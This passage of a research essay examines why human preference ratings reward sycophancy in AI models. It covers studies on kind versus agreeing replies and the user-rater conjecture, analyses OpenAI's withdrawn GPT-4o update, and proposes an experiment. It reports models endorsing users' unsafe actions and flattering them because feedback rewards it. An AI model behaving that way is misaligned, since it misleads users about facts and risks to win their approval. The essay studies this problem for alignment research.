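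Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. If a category had about 100 comparisons and half were ties, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. The smaller figures for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment could then easily be chance.

### Kindness without agreement

An experiment on moral advice shows that raters can like kindness for its own sake. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, along with replies that said they had. Language models rewrote each reply to acknowledge the poster's point of view and soften the wording, without changing the verdict.

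The researchers showed each of 200 participants five posts. Participants first said whether they thought the poster was in the wrong, then compared the two replies. They rated the rewritten versions of people's comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.13 points for replies originally written by a model, perhaps because those were already polite. Participants also thought posters would be more likely to listen to the kinder replies.

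The same overall pattern held among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, so taking the poster's side doesn't explain why they chose the kinder reply. They weren't rewarding agreement either, since both replies reached the same verdict. The third cause therefore includes two different preferences. If raters know better but like kindness, a developer can keep using them and train the assistant on warm corrections, but no wording of a correction will fully satisfy raters who want the user to hear that he is right.

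Isley and colleagues also found that common measures of sycophancy don't distinguish kindness from giving in. When they rewrote a larger set of human comments, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the kinder versions scored as much more sycophantic. Three of the four measures came from ELEPHANT, Myra Cheng and colleagues' test of what they call social sycophancy. It counts validating the user, being indirect, and accepting the user's framing as sycophantic.

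According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Cheng's ELEPHANT paper found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred responses than in rejected ones across four preference datasets. Raters' liking for courtesy may explain some of the difference. A fairer test would count only pairs in which the two responses reach different verdicts.

### Users as judges of their own conversations

According to the user-rater conjecture, users' ratings should produce more sycophantic rewards than independent raters' ratings if users are more likely to share the false belief and more pleased to hear that they are right. Sharma and colleagues relied on a similar idea in their misconception experiment. They expected more reliable judgements because the raters were not the users who held the misconceptions.

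The conjecture is plausible but not obviously true. A user knows things that an outsider doesn't, such as what he meant and what he has already tried, so he may be the better judge of whether agreement is appropriate. An independent rater can also believe the same popular myth as the user. Replacing the man on warfarin with a stranger who believes the same theory about ibuprofen would not help the developer, even though the stranger has no sore back to treat.

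A direct test would have users and independent raters judge the same responses to the same false claims, but such tests are hard to find. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and the other two datasets fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in prompts, instructions and responses. For example, Chatbot Arena usually compares responses from two different models, so a user may prefer the more agreeable response because it is better in other ways. The contrast is also smaller on contested moral claims, where the margin was 14.7 points in HH-RLHF and 19.6 in Chatbot Arena.

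*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), another study by Cheng and colleagues, gives more direct evidence about users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarise it as finding that AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical, and that users could prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships. A developer who follows user ratings therefore has an incentive to keep the sycophancy. But users' preference for it doesn't show that outsiders would have chosen differently, which the conjecture requires.

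Outsiders can notice sycophancy when they read someone else's conversation. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), research assistants rated conversations with an ordinary chatbot and with one the researchers made more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot's conversations higher for flattery and agreement, by roughly 0.7 to 1.2 points on nine-point scales. But an outsider who notices flattery might still like it, and users may notice it too.

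### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had adjusted the model's default personality to make it feel more intuitive and effective. The company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, and it wrote that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

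Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a second post, in which OpenAI explained that the update added a reward signal based on those thumbs ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

That explanation leaves open how far users rewarded flattery. Suppose the main signal gave wrong agreement 0.5 less reward than correction, and the developer moved half the weight to user ratings. If users rated the two equally, the reward gap would shrink from −0.5 to −0.25, and the combined reward would still favour correction. If users rated wrong agreement 0.5 higher, the gap would be zero, and any further weight on user ratings would make it positive. OpenAI's account is consistent with both cases. OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases (quoted in Willison, 2025).

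Unlike a rater comparing a pair of responses, a user who presses thumbs-up has normally seen only one. The man on warfarin could approve the dosing schedule without reading a correction, so his rating doesn't show that he would have preferred the schedule to a good explanation of the danger.

According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, some expert testers reported before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

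The A/B tests were a poor check on this update because they measured whether users liked the model, and the update had trained the model partly on whether users liked its responses. If the fault lay in users' taste for flattery, a more flattering model would also have done better in the tests. The testers judged the model separately from the users, and they apparently noticed the change in manner without special knowledge of any subject. That suggests independence mattered more than subject expertise here, though a vague report from a few testers is weak evidence for ranking the causes.

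### An experiment to separate the causes

Existing datasets can't settle the matter because knowledge, authorship and subject vary together in them. An experiment could vary each one separately:

1. Participants say whether they accept a long list of statements, and how sure they are. The list includes everyday facts, specialist facts and judgements about conduct on which nearly everyone agrees. Some of the statements are true and some are false.
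2. Each participant writes a message to an assistant based on a statement that he or she accepts. That makes the participant a user-rater who really holds the belief.
3. The researchers prepare four responses to each message: a warm agreement, a blunt agreement, a warm disagreement and a blunt disagreement. They keep length and confidence the same.
4. The author and several independent raters judge the same pairs. Some of the independent raters share the author's belief, some reject it and some have no opinion.
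5. A random half of the raters first read a reliable source about the claim.
6. Raters say which response is better and, separately, which is more accurate.

Random assignment in the fifth step matters because people who already know about warfarin may differ from other raters in many other ways. The fourth step separates belief from authorship, which Chatbot Arena can't do. Each cause predicts a different pattern when the user is wrong:

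| Comparison | Raters don't know | Raters share the belief | Raters know better but like kindness or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the source or without it | Many more corrections win with it | More win, but fewer among confident raters | Little change |
| Author or independent rater with the same belief | No difference | No difference | Authors choose more wrong agreements, if they enjoy being told they are right |
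| "Better" or "more accurate" | Same choice | Same choice | Different choices |
| Warm or blunt correction | Warmth helps somewhat | Warmth helps little | Warmth helps a lot if they like kindness, and less if they like agreement |
| Specialist facts or conduct | Errors mostly on specialist facts | Errors wherever the belief is common | Errors on both |

The messages in which the user is right will reveal whether the source has only made raters favour whichever response disagrees.

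If Hosking and colleagues were right about first impressions, a rater who likes the kinder response may sincerely call it more accurate when asked, so her preference would look like ignorance. Asking some raters only which response is more accurate and others only which is better would show whether one question affects the other.

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) used part of this design to study a different subject. People rated their own conversations with a chatbot, and three outsiders rated some of the same conversations. The researchers told the outsiders to judge as if they were the users. A test of the user-rater conjecture should drop that instruction, because it asks the outsiders to imitate the users they are being compared with.

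The researchers should also spread the experimental conditions evenly over each rater's working day. If raters judged all the moral claims at the end of a long shift, their tiredness could be mistaken for a liking for agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain or distress may change what raters reward, whether or not a response agrees with the user. Raters with the same working conditions might all shift in the same direction. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content.

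The experiment would be fairly large but feasible, at roughly 3,100 judgements. It would have eight groups, combining two levels of knowledge, two of authorship and two types of claim. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often raters prefer the correction takes about 390 judgements in each group. Testing whether knowledge affects authors less than independent raters would take about twice as many per group, and more still if each person judges several pairs.

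The experiment's main weakness is that people care less about a belief from a questionnaire than about a sore back or a sick child, so it would probably understate how much users like to be told they are right. A company with a live product could reduce this problem by using real conversations. With users' permission, it could take conversations they had rated thumbs-up, write a good correction wherever the assistant had wrongly agreed, and show both responses to the user and to independent raters.
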